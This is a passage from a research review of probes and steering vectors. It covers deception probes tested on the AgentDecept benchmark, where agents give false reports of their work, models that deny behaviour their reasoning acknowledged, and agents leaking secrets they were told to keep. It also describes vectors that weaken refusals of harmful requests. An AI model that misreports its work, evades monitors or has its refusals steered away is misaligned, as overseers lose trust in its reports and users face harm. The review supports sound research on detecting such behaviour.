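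But the test included only denials where the model's private reasoning had acknowledged the behaviour. The extra maths answer also put evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the task easier whatever the model believed before. The researchers point out that this model tends to reason "I am trained to do X" while others reason "I do X", and that this may confuse the probe. That explanation seems at least as plausible as the model lacking the belief. Without independent evidence of what a model believes, almost any lie the probe misses could be counted as an honest answer.

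### Reading one model's transcript with another

Developers can't always get activations from the agent itself. *AgentDecept* tests a workaround, in which a smaller open model reads the finished transcript and the probe uses that model's activations. The benchmark has 477 versions of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, with added pressure from a manager's message, a faulty tool or a limit on searches. An automatic judge compared the agents' reports with what they had actually done. It found deception in 0% to 25% of the runs where it reached a verdict, depending on the agent's model.

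The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations on transcripts from Gemini agents and took the highest token score. The table gives recall for explicit false claims and for a combined detector that also covers omissions and evasive wording.

| False positive rate per turn | False claims | All three kinds of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The AUROC was 0.979 for false claims and 0.943 for the combined detector. Only 37 transcripts had false claims, so 18.9% is 7 transcripts and 56.8% is 21. Small changes in the threshold evidently make a large difference.

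The false positive rates are harder to interpret, because they apply to turns while recall applies to whole transcripts. If alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of harmless transcripts with 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark. The AUROC allows a better estimate. At the threshold that gives the 2% rate, the probe missed 16 of the 37 false claims, so any harmless transcript that triggered an alarm must have outscored all 16. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the harmless transcript can outscore the false claim in at most 2.1% of all pairs of the two. At most about 5% of the harmless transcripts can therefore have triggered an alarm, which suggests that false alarms cluster strongly within a few transcripts.

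Since GLM-4.7-Flash didn't carry out the tasks, its activations can't show what the Gemini agent believed. The probe is more like a text monitor that detects contradictions between a report and earlier tool results. That may be enough to catch false claims about completed work, but it would not reveal a hidden goal that leaves no trace in the transcript.

### Unseen tools and scenarios

Other researchers have trained probes directly on agent transcripts, so the probes don't have to transfer from chats to agents, though they still have to work in new settings. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained two probes at the bank Barclays. One predicts whether an agent needs a tool for its next step, and the other predicts whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. They then applied both probes, without changing the thresholds, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard,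 a benchmark with different tools and a different transcript format.

| Probe | Model | Accuracy on held-out transcripts of the familiar kind | Agreement with the labels on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Tool needed | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Risk of the call | GPT-OSS 20B | 90.3% | 46.6% |
| Risk of the call | Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 43.7% |

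These probes read features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. Probes on the ordinary activations did better on the risk task but fell just as sharply, from 94.0% and 96.3% to about 52%.

The original risk scores are less impressive than they look, because 876 of the 987 calls in the familiar data for GPT-OSS were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been 88.8% accurate. The researchers also based the labels on keywords in the tools' names and had to match those keywords to a new set of tools. Some of the drop may therefore come from a different mix of risks and from inconsistent labels. In one trading episode, the probe rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up information. Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibrating for new tools, and Gao's audit of prompt-injection monitors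 supports the same conclusion.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had more success with unseen scenarios. In this study, one agent repeatedly asks another for a secret, such as a price or an access token, that the second agent's operator has told it not to share. The second agent often refuses for several rounds, then gives in. A linear probe reads the second agent's activations just before each reply and predicts whether that reply will contain the secret.

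Raghav trained the probe on five scenarios, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each scenario. On Qwen3 32B, the AUROC was 0.96 for the held-out scenarios and 0.98 for later episodes from scenarios the probe had already seen, so switching to a new scenario lowered it only slightly. However, all six scenarios share one template, in which the agent reads a file and writes a short report. The AUROC also compares replies only within the same scenario and round, so an offset between scenarios would not affect it.

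On the later episodes, the probe caught 82% of the leaks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless replies. An untrained text monitor caught 26% at a similar false-positive rate. But a simple classifier based on word counts, trained on the same examples as the probe, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage over the text monitor therefore came from training on labelled examples of this situation, not from reading activations.

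The probe also flagged replies that shared the information with permission, so it seems to predict disclosure more than rule-breaking. Frequent false alarms are another problem in long exchanges. Raghav found that stopping the agent at the first alarm would end most harmless episodes, and that adding a text monitor as a second check didn't solve this.

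## Steering vectors under new prompts and tasks

A developer who builds a steering vector from short questions needs it to shift behaviour in the same direction on other prompts. Tan and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of this on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, short-sightedness and willingness to accept new goals.

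### Measuring how well a vector works

For each question, Tan and colleagues compared the model's logits for the two answers, which are the scores it converts into probabilities:

logit difference = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

They averaged this difference over the questions at seven steering strengths λ and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the vector's "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector pushes away from the trait it was built to increase. Here is an example with invented numbers:

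| Prompt | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = +1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | 1.5 |
| With an instruction against the trait | −3.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The vector keeps 80% of its steerability under the new prompt. But the model is still more likely to give the answer without the trait at every steering strength shown, because the instruction made the answer with the trait less likely before steering. A vector with high steerability may therefore still fail to overcome an instruction.

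Tan and colleagues varied the prompts by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans", either as the system prompt or before the user's question. In two of their four tests, they built the vector with ordinary prompts and applied it where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the other two, they built it with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait and applied it where the user's message did the opposite.

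Traits that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly still easy to steer under the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and new prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the traits, and average steerability fell under the new prompts, especially for Qwen.

Transfer was somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two prompts, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is a problem because developers often want a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. The difference in behaviour correlated much more strongly with the similarity of the vectors' directions (−0.63 and −0.86), so two prompts can give quite different vectors without much loss of transfer.

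The experiment changed what the prompts asked for but kept each model's standard chat template, so it provides little evidence about changes of format. It also measured only the choice between two answer tokens. Tan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these choices usually agree with what a model writes in longer answers, but they didn't test whether transfer measured on these choices also holds in longer answers.

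### Examples that move the wrong way

A steering vector's effect varies a lot between questions, which its average effect doesn't show. For several traits, the vector lowered the preference for the intended answer on almost half of the questions, even with the original prompts.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B showed the trait, so that the vector wouldn't just favour one letter, but the models were still easier to steer towards some answers than others. On a set about accepting new goals, for example, steering worked better when the trait was answer B, while on a set about self-awareness it worked better for A. Steering also tended to work better when the trait matched "Yes" rather than "No".

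This differs from an ordinary preference for "Yes", which would move the starting point but not the slope. Balancing the training data didn't remove it. Some of a vector's effect on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from the answer format, and developers can't assume that this part will carry over to free text.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the wide variation on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the set. This supports the earlier result, but it isn't independent evidence about other models or kinds of prompt.

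### Seven ways to build the same vector

Braun and colleagues also varied the prompts used to build each vector. They made seven prompt types by combining three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction for or against the trait, and five worked examples. They tested every vector on the same plain questions.

Vectors built from all seven prompt types moved the average answer in the intended direction, and no type was clearly better than the rest. Yet the cosine similarity between vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. Sampling noise doesn't explain this spread, because vectors built from different samples of a few hundred prompts of the same type had a similarity above 0.99.

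One possible explanation is that the vectors share a small useful part and differ in parts that hardly affect the answer. Suppose only the first entry of an activation affects the answer. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but adding either one raises the first entry by 1.

This can't be the full explanation, because if the other parts had no effect, the vectors would succeed and fail on the same questions. Braun, who extended the study in a master's thesis, found that they often don't. The average effects of different prompt types were closely correlated across traits, with many correlations above 0.8, but the correlations across single questions were mixed. Vectors built from five worked examples without filled-in answers were negatively correlated with several others. The other parts of a vector therefore seem to affect individual answers, although their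 effects largely cancel out in the average.

More elaborate prompts didn't make steering reliable either. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. A developer can probably use any of these prompt types if only the average effect matters, but switching between them may change which users get the opposite effect.

### Predicting which traits can be steered

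Two measurements on the training data predicted how well a steering vector would work. One is how closely the training pairs agree. The steering vector is the mean of the pairs' differences in activations, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and that mean.

| Trait (invented) | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Steering vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.93 |
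| Scattered | (4, 0) | (3, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 0) | 0.46 |

Both traits give the same vector, (2, 0), but it suits only the first. In pair 3 of the scattered trait, the activation moves left and down when the trait is shown, so adding (2, 0) pushes it slightly the wrong way.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates activations with the trait from those without it. Braun measures each activation's position along the vector and calculates d′, the signal-to-noise ratio already used for probes. It is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. If both groups are normally distributed and d′ is 1, about 16% of the activations without the trait lie beyond the average for those with it. With that much overlap, a single fixed vector describes the difference between the groups poorly.

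Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. A developer can calculate both measures before steering and use them to rule out traits for which steering is unlikely to work.

Agreement between pairs is less useful for choosing a prompt type. Adding instructions or worked examples increased agreement, and with instructions and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a stable vector on most traits. But those vectors didn't steer better, probably because repeating one instruction in every prompt adds the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference has much to do with the trait.

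Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the two groups almost perfectly, even for traits where steering worked badly. But Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier could separate almost any 1,000 of them, even with random labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that a good probe can exist where a good steering vector doesn't. Similar separation on held-out activations would be stronger evidence.

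### From style prompts to summaries and emails

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, since most users want longer text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tests 36 vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone, rhyme or frequent emojis. To build them, the researchers had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with instructions to use or avoid each style. They then applied the vectors while the models summarised documents or wrote emails.

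Some styles were hard to produce even on the short questions. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the most steerable styles in both models, while rhyme, screenplays and the third person were among the least. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the end of a line, but steering applies the vector with equal strength at every token.

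Moving to summaries and emails changed the results a lot. Second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, and more styles lost strength in summaries than in emails. But tweet style became more pronounced in both models, so a new task doesn't always weaken a vector. The study charts these changes trait by trait and doesn't give an average drop.

At least two other factors may have contributed to the drops. Subbiah and colleagues chose each vector's layer and strength to get the best score on a handful of the short questions, so scores were likely to fall somewhat on any new prompts. They also describe different automatic judges for the short questions and the writing tasks. The results show that settings tuned on short questions are unreliable for other tasks, but they don't show how much of the loss comes from the vector's direction.

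### Several vectors at once

Users often want more than one change, such as an email that is formal and brief. Subbiah and colleagues first combined two vectors on the short questions, where each vector had worked on its own. The table gives the average score for the two styles and a coherence score for the text, both out of 100.

| Method | Qwen: style score | Qwen: loss compared with one vector | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style score | Llama: loss compared with one vector | Llama: coherence |
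|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

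Every method lost at least 15.7 points. Only the equal-length methods kept average coherence above 75, the minimum used when tuning single vectors.

They then combined up to four vectors on the summaries and emails. With four, the judge gave most methods an average score of zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2, where zero means no sign of the requested styles and negative scores mean the opposite styles.

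Part of this loss comes from averaging. When two vectors of equal length are averaged, each contributes half of the total strength, and with four, each contributes a quarter. Subbiah and colleagues kept the total strength fixed as they added vectors, and the text from the equal-length methods became more coherent, as expected with weaker steering. They suggest raising the strength for larger combinations. This might recover some of the effect, but developers would have to retune the strength each time they add a vector.

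### From chat to a tool-using agent

No study seems to have directly tested steering across chat templates, and few have tested moving a vector from chat to an agent. The closest is *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026), which compared ordinary chat with ReAct, a format in which an agent alternates between reasoning in writing, calling tools and reading the results.

Pinto built a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in chat, then used it to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The request was identical in both settings, and the agent's one tool always returned the same value. Pinto summarised the results as a ratio:

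transfer ratio = change in behaviour in the agent / change in behaviour in chat

| Model | Transfer ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.00 | 1.68–2.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.41 | 1.14–1.77 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.26 | 0.96–1.66 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.24 | 0.99–1.55 |
| Starling 7B | 1.14 | 0.92–1.43 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.43 | 0.29–0.60 |

The same vector had twice the effect in the agent on Gemma 2 and less than half the effect on Yi. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on Qwen2.5, so the change in that model wasn't just a general disturbance. Pinto left out models that refused almost everything or almost nothing, because a ratio means little when behaviour can hardly change in one direction.

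In the three models that Pinto checked, the shift the vector produced in later layers was 0.83 to 1.16 times as large in the agent as in chat, so the vector hadn't substantially weakened by then. Its effect differed because behaviour responded to that shift more strongly in one setting than in the other. A developer who checks only that a vector still shows up in the activations could miss a large change in its effect.

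The ReAct format itself seems to be responsible, because the effect changed before the agent had read any tool result, and splitting the request over two ordinary chat turns didn't reproduce the change. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that the prompt scaffold alone makes a model strongly inclined to call a tool, so a scaffold can evidently change a model's starting point before any steering.

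A different starting point could explain some of the ratios, because the same push on the log odds changes the probability of a very unlikely behaviour less. Pinto tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 with the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, in which context changes only the starting point. The formula was compatible with the results for sycophancy, but its prediction was off by 67 percentage points for a vector that made the model refuse harmless requests. So context can also change the vector's effect, at least for some behaviours. In Gemma's conversation about chakras, it reversed the effect.

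Pinto later revised the paper to stop relying on a single ratio, which depends on the steering strength. The revision instead compares the strengths at the midpoint of each response curve. In four of the five main comparisons, steering took less strength in the agent setting than in chat. It took more in Llama 3.1 8B, but that result was no longer statistically clear under a stricter fitting rule.

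Nobody can yet predict the shift reliably. Pinto used a measure that had ranked the earlier models perfectly to predict that Gemma 3 12B would need more strength in the agent, but it needed less. Activation length didn't explain the shift either. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, which should make a fixed vector more powerful in every model, including Llama. Pinto therefore advises developers to test a range of strengths in the agent itself, which is sensible given how much the results vary.

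These models have at most 12 billion parameters, and a real agent's environment is much more complex than one simple tool. The experiment is still the best available evidence that a steering strength chosen in chat can be wrong for an agent.

### Vectors built inside an agent

A developer can avoid having to transfer a vector from chat to an agent by building it in the agent's own format. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* to control how often a model uses tools. They gave models a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, then ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to start its reply with a tool call. The vector is the mean activation for the top-ranked questions minus the mean for the bottom-ranked ones.

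At a steering strength of −2, all five models stopped calling tools. At +2, four models called a tool on every question, and Qwen3 4B increased its rate of tool calls from 7% to 82%. Qwen3 4B still chose suitable tools. For example, it used the calculator for 99% of the arithmetic questions on which it called a tool. On questions about obscure facts, searching more raised its accuracy from 29% to 56%.

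The vector also worked on six tools that Chen and colleagues did not use to build it, including email, translation and stock prices. At a strength of −2, it suppressed calls to five of the six tools more strongly than vectors built for those specific tools. The size of this advantage matters little in practice, because even in its weakest case the general vector reduced the probability of starting with a tool call by a factor of more than 500 million, and the specific vectors were nearly as strong.

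The new tools used the same calling format as the old ones, and the test questions came from templates that made the right tool obvious. The result therefore shows that steering transfers to new tools, but not that it transfers to a new scaffold. High steering strengths also caused errors. Qwen3 4B produced malformed calls starting at a strength of +3, while Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS called tools that didn't exist. A rising call rate could partly reflect such errors, so operators should count valid calls.

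Where a vector is applied also limits what it can do. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors, built from two or three requests per tool, that can switch a model from one tool to another. A vector applied at the last layer, before the reply starts, affects only the first token, so it can't switch between two tools whose names both begin with "get_" and differ only in later tokens. Steering that works on a list of tools with distinct first tokens might therefore fail on a list where many names start the same way.

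Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered five agent traits in a larger Qwen model and concluded that the traits shared a single "agency axis". A vector meant for one trait may therefore change the others too, which is another reason to check for side effects. Neither Yap nor Chen and colleagues tested a vector built in chat.

Changing the model can cause similar problems. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction for cognitive biases that worked in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason, even under the same procedure. Developers should therefore repeat the tests after a model update.

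### Steering that depends on the context

If the steering a model needs varies with the prompt, the intervention can vary too. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to limit persona drift, steers only when an activation falls below a minimum. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also aims to steer only when necessary, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) replace the fixed vector with small changes to the weights that control attention in every layer. They train these changes on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many different concepts. The changes stay fixed after training, but their effect on the activations depends on the tokens in the prompt, so the method could in principle handle a trait whose direction changes from one context to another.

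The method is closer to fine-tuning than to ordinary steering. It uses the same trained weights for every concept, so the input has to specify which concept to express. It also needs a training run, unlike an ordinary steering vector.

Jafari and colleagues trained one version of MetaSteer for each of six models and tested it without further training. On AxBench, which scores how well a response expresses a concept while following the user's instruction, MetaSteer beat prompting on all six models. Its combined scores ranged from 1.51 to 1.62 out of 2, compared with 0.97 to 1.53 for prompting. On a personality benchmark, MetaSteer and prompting scored nearly the same.

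Jafari and colleagues describe three further tests as "agentic", but none involves an agent that uses tools. Two are games about dividing money, in which they steer the model towards an emotion and check whether its behaviour changes in the same direction as people's. MetaSteer scored 15 to 22 points out of 30 and beat the emotional prompts used for comparison on five of the six models. But an intervention that moved behaviour up or down at random would score about 15, so several of these results are close to chance. In the third test, a set of branching social scenarios, MetaSteer did better on five models and almost equally well on the sixth.

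These comparisons are mostly with prompting, so they don't show that context-dependent steering transfers better than a fixed vector. A more direct test would apply both to the same model in chat and in an agent, and count how many examples each moves the wrong way. A fixed vector may be enough for changes that affect the whole text, such as a different language or output format. For these changes, MetaSteer moved activations in much the same direction as an ordinary steering vector. The directions were less similar for concepts such as how an argument is framed.

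MetaSteer's ability to steer models towards concepts it wasn't trained on also carries a risk, because those concepts can be harmful. When Jafari and colleagues split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a risky concept to steer towards, MetaSteer weakened the models' refusals in some cases.

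## Steering over long answers and many turns

Most tests of steering vectors measure one short reply. In a long answer or a conversation, the model's input also includes text it generated under steering, so the effect of steering on the first reply may poorly predict its effect on the twentieth.

### How a push reaches later tokens

To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, a language model keeps a cache. At each layer, it stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, both computed from that token's activation. The key determines how much later tokens attend to this one, and the value is the information they receive. If an operator adds a steering vector at layer 21, the keys and values in the layers above are computed from steered activations. They continue to affect later tokens even after the operator stops steering.

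The steering vector shifts each token's activation at layer 21 only once. The shifts don't accumulate from token to token because the lower layers, where the vector isn't applied, compute that activation from the text. But steering also changes which words the model writes, and those words affect the activations at every layer. Rebuilding the cache between turns with steering switched off would therefore remove the steered activations but not the steered text.

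In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide a mistake, then steered it towards honesty. Constant steering of the generated tokens alone raised its honesty score from 24 to 38 out of 100. When they also steered the prompt tokens, the score rose to 75. The prompt's wording was the same, so the extra gain must have started with the steered states that the model cached while processing the prompt.

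The effect of steering at a constant strength throughout a conversation could fade as other material fills the context, hold steady or grow. Under the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, it could grow if each steered reply acts as another example of the trait. With the constants used earlier (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), a model steered by a vector that adds 2 to the log odds has a 12% chance of showing the trait at first, 50% after four such replies and 73% after nine. Context can also reverse a vector's effect, as in Gemma's conversation about chakras.

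Steering can fail over time in two ways. The text may stay readable but stop showing the trait, or it may break down, often into repetition, even if the trait remains. Stronger steering might help with the first problem but would probably make the second worse.

### Twenty turns with Qwen3 8B

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of loss in Qwen3 8B. They steered the model towards five concepts, including islands, textures and negative reviews of art, and ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method. After the first request, the user sent a fixed series of generic follow-ups. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a rating of 1 was enough to pass. The table compares the average of the first three turns with that of the last three.

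| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Standard difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt asking for the concept | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

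The standard vector kept its effect, but the replies became less fluent and fell into repetitive loops. The system prompt lost its effect, though the replies stayed fluent. A developer who measured only the concept would have seen almost no change in the standard vector's effect over 20 turns, because the concept rating ignores grammar and coherence, so a repetitive loop of words about islands can pass.

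CCS scored 9 points higher than the system prompt, a difference of only about 8 replies out of 90. After the first turn, nobody rated whether replies addressed the user's request. In single-turn tests that included this rating, prompting beat every steering method on this kind of concept. The fluency judge also rated each reply separately, so its scores don't account for replies that repeated earlier ones.

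### What the new method changes

A difference of means includes anything that the examples of a concept have in common, such as their topic, style or length. CCS tries to remove these extras. It first measures how far the concept's mean lies from the average of all the concepts' means:

δ = mean for this concept − average of the means for all concepts

It then looks for directions in which this concept's activations spread more than those of the other concepts:

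A = S(this concept) − r × average of S(other concepts)

The matrix S measures how far activations spread around the common centre in each direction, and r sets how strongly to penalise spread that other concepts share. CCS keeps the k leading eigenvectors of A (the directions with the highest values) and drops the part of δ outside them.

Suppose the first entry of an activation reflects the concept, the second reflects the topic, the two don't vary together, and δ = (2, 1). The average squared distances from the centre are 5 and 10 for this concept and 1 and 12 for the others, so the differences are 4 and −2. If r is 1, only the first direction is kept, and δ becomes (2, 0), without the topic.

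Xenos and colleagues tested this by taking about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The centred vector's score fell by 46% without the projection and by 12% with it. CCS therefore seems to remove an unwanted topic, but the test covered only a single turn, so it doesn't show that unwanted topics cause loops in long conversations.

Strength could also explain the loops. In single-turn tests on the same five concepts, the best strength for the standard vector was 0.9 to 1.0 times the activation's length for four of them. For CCS it was 0.5 to 0.7. If the conversations used similar settings, the standard vector was usually applied at a much higher strength. That may have been necessary, since a vector that contains less of the concept has to be longer to have the same effect. But only 65% of the standard vector's replies were fluent in the first three turns, so it was already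 damaging the text. A comparison at equal initial fluency would show more clearly whether CCS degrades less over a conversation.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues compared a constant push with two methods that first check where each token's activation lies along the steering direction. A logistic regression classifier, trained on honest and dishonest answers, supplies a boundary. The first method moves any token below the boundary to a fixed target on the honest side. The second mirrors it across the boundary, so that tokens just below it hardly move. Both leave the other tokens alone. Here is an invented example with the boundary at 0:

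| Position before steering | Constant push of 4 | Move to a target at 3 | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| −0.2 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| +1.0 | +5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

In the conversations, the mirror method moved tokens three or four times as far as in this example.

The researchers tested two traits, each with a system prompt that told Llama 3.3 70B to do the opposite. The table gives scores out of 100 for single replies, using the same settings they later used in conversations.

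| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Harmful system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Constant push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The experiments used 20 five-turn honesty conversations about a concealed failure and 40 ten-turn compassion conversations with a simulated user in distress. All three methods restored the trait in both settings, so none clearly lost its effect. Coherence declined only with the constant push, and only in the compassion conversations.

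The methods differed more clearly in repetition. With the constant push, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single compassionate reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. It rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. In the honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% for all three. The constant push also led to the most repetition of earlier turns, and the mirror method to the least. Some repetition of earlier turns is expected because a longer conversation contains more text to repeat, and it increased without steering too.

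The selective methods depend on a frozen classifier, so they share a probe's problem with thresholds. On Llama, many tokens from ordinary questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved them even though nothing was wrong. This lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 16 points, compared with about 13 for the constant push and 3 for the mirror method. On Qwen3.6 27B, the target method lowered accuracy by less than one point. A developer would have to check where ordinary traffic falls relative to the boundary before leaving such a method on.

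### Letting the push fade

An earlier remedy reduces the strength as the answer goes on. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step reasoning and found that a strong constant push could produce "Since Since Since…". Xie therefore made the strength depend on the number of tokens generated so far, t:

strength = α / (1 + ωt)^k

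With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the steering strength falls from 400 at the first token to 25 at the third and 0.6 at the ninth. Accuracy was lower with mild decay (k = 1) than with k = 3 or 4.

A push this brief can still affect the whole answer, because the model continues from the words already written. Here it did little more than produce a good opening. Gemma 2 9B solved 49.1% of the GSM8K maths problems with the fading push, 48.7% when Xie instead added the word "to" at the end of the prompt, and 22.3% with neither.

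These were short maths answers, so they don't show whether decay helps in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues suggest using decay for conversations of more than 20 turns. But if the steering fades within ten tokens, an operator who wants the trait in every reply would probably have to restart the steering each turn, and steered text would still accumulate in the conversation.

### Removing doubt from long reasoning

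*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tries to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3 1.7B by discouraging the self-checks that often begin with "Wait". It steers less often instead of less strongly, adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, scaled to the activation's norm. To build the vector, Vitenko has one model describe an activation in words, edits the description so that it predicts the next step of the solution instead of a check, and has another model turn both descriptions back into activations. The vector is the average difference between the two activations across 35 points in a single solution.

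Vitenko counts a paragraph as doubtful if its first sentence contains one of 13 English words or phrases. In an early test that steered at every paragraph break, the vector removed 99% to 100% of these paragraphs, from the start of the answer up to the 50th paragraph. The effect didn't fade, although the later figures come only from unusually long answers.

On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the final version of VERS, which starts after 256 tokens, removed 89% of the doubtful paragraphs and shortened answers by 31%. For comparison, Vitenko added three random vectors at the same places and strength. Their effect on doubt ranged from a 5% increase to a 33% decrease, and they made answers 5% to 8% longer. This comparison supports the choice of direction, but it measures effects over whole answers, so it doesn't show how a random vector's effect changes from paragraph to paragraph.

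Vitenko tested the effect of the cache separately from that of the text by running the same 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the vector. The probabilities of 99.1% of the later tokens changed by less than 20%, which leaves about nine tokens with larger changes in a 1,000-token answer. The cache mattered much more in the honesty experiment, probably because the researchers there steered every token of the prompt rather than one token per paragraph.

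The near-total removal of doubt may be overstated, because the count misses checks written in other languages, and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard competition problems. Steering lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.1 on the MATH problems and 7.0 on the competition problems. The text seems to have stayed readable. A language model that wasn't told which solutions were steered accepted 83.5% of the correct steered ones as worked examples for students, compared with 85.0% of the unsteered ones.

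### Why one vector collapses and another holds

A plausible reason that VERS stays stable while the standard vector collapses is that VERS makes far fewer pushes. It has made about 50 by the 50th paragraph, while a conversation of 20 replies with up to 300 tokens each can contain 6,000. Both methods use vectors about as long as the activation, at least for most of the concepts if Xenos and colleagues kept their single-turn settings.

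Infrequent steering can still be unstable. When Vitenko reversed the vector at the same strength to encourage doubt, 55% of answers reached the length limit, compared with 0.75% without steering. Encouraging doubt makes answers longer, which creates more paragraph breaks to steer at and more doubtful text for the model to continue. Discouraging doubt does the opposite, so this trait may be unusually easy to suppress for a long time. Stability also depends on strength. Vitenko normally used a strength of 1.5 times the activation's norm to steer a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model away from doubt. At 2 times the norm, 39% of attempts reached the limit.

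Llama repeated itself more when steered towards compassion than towards honesty. This could be due to the trait or to differences between the conversations. The compassion conversations were twice as long, and the user kept asking for comfort. In the honesty conversations, the user asked about a new detail each turn, which gave the model something new to say.

The results appear to disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Vitenko's 50-paragraph result covers the trait but not fluency. The standard vector in the 20-turn test would also have looked stable if judged only by its trait, which went from 51% to 50%.

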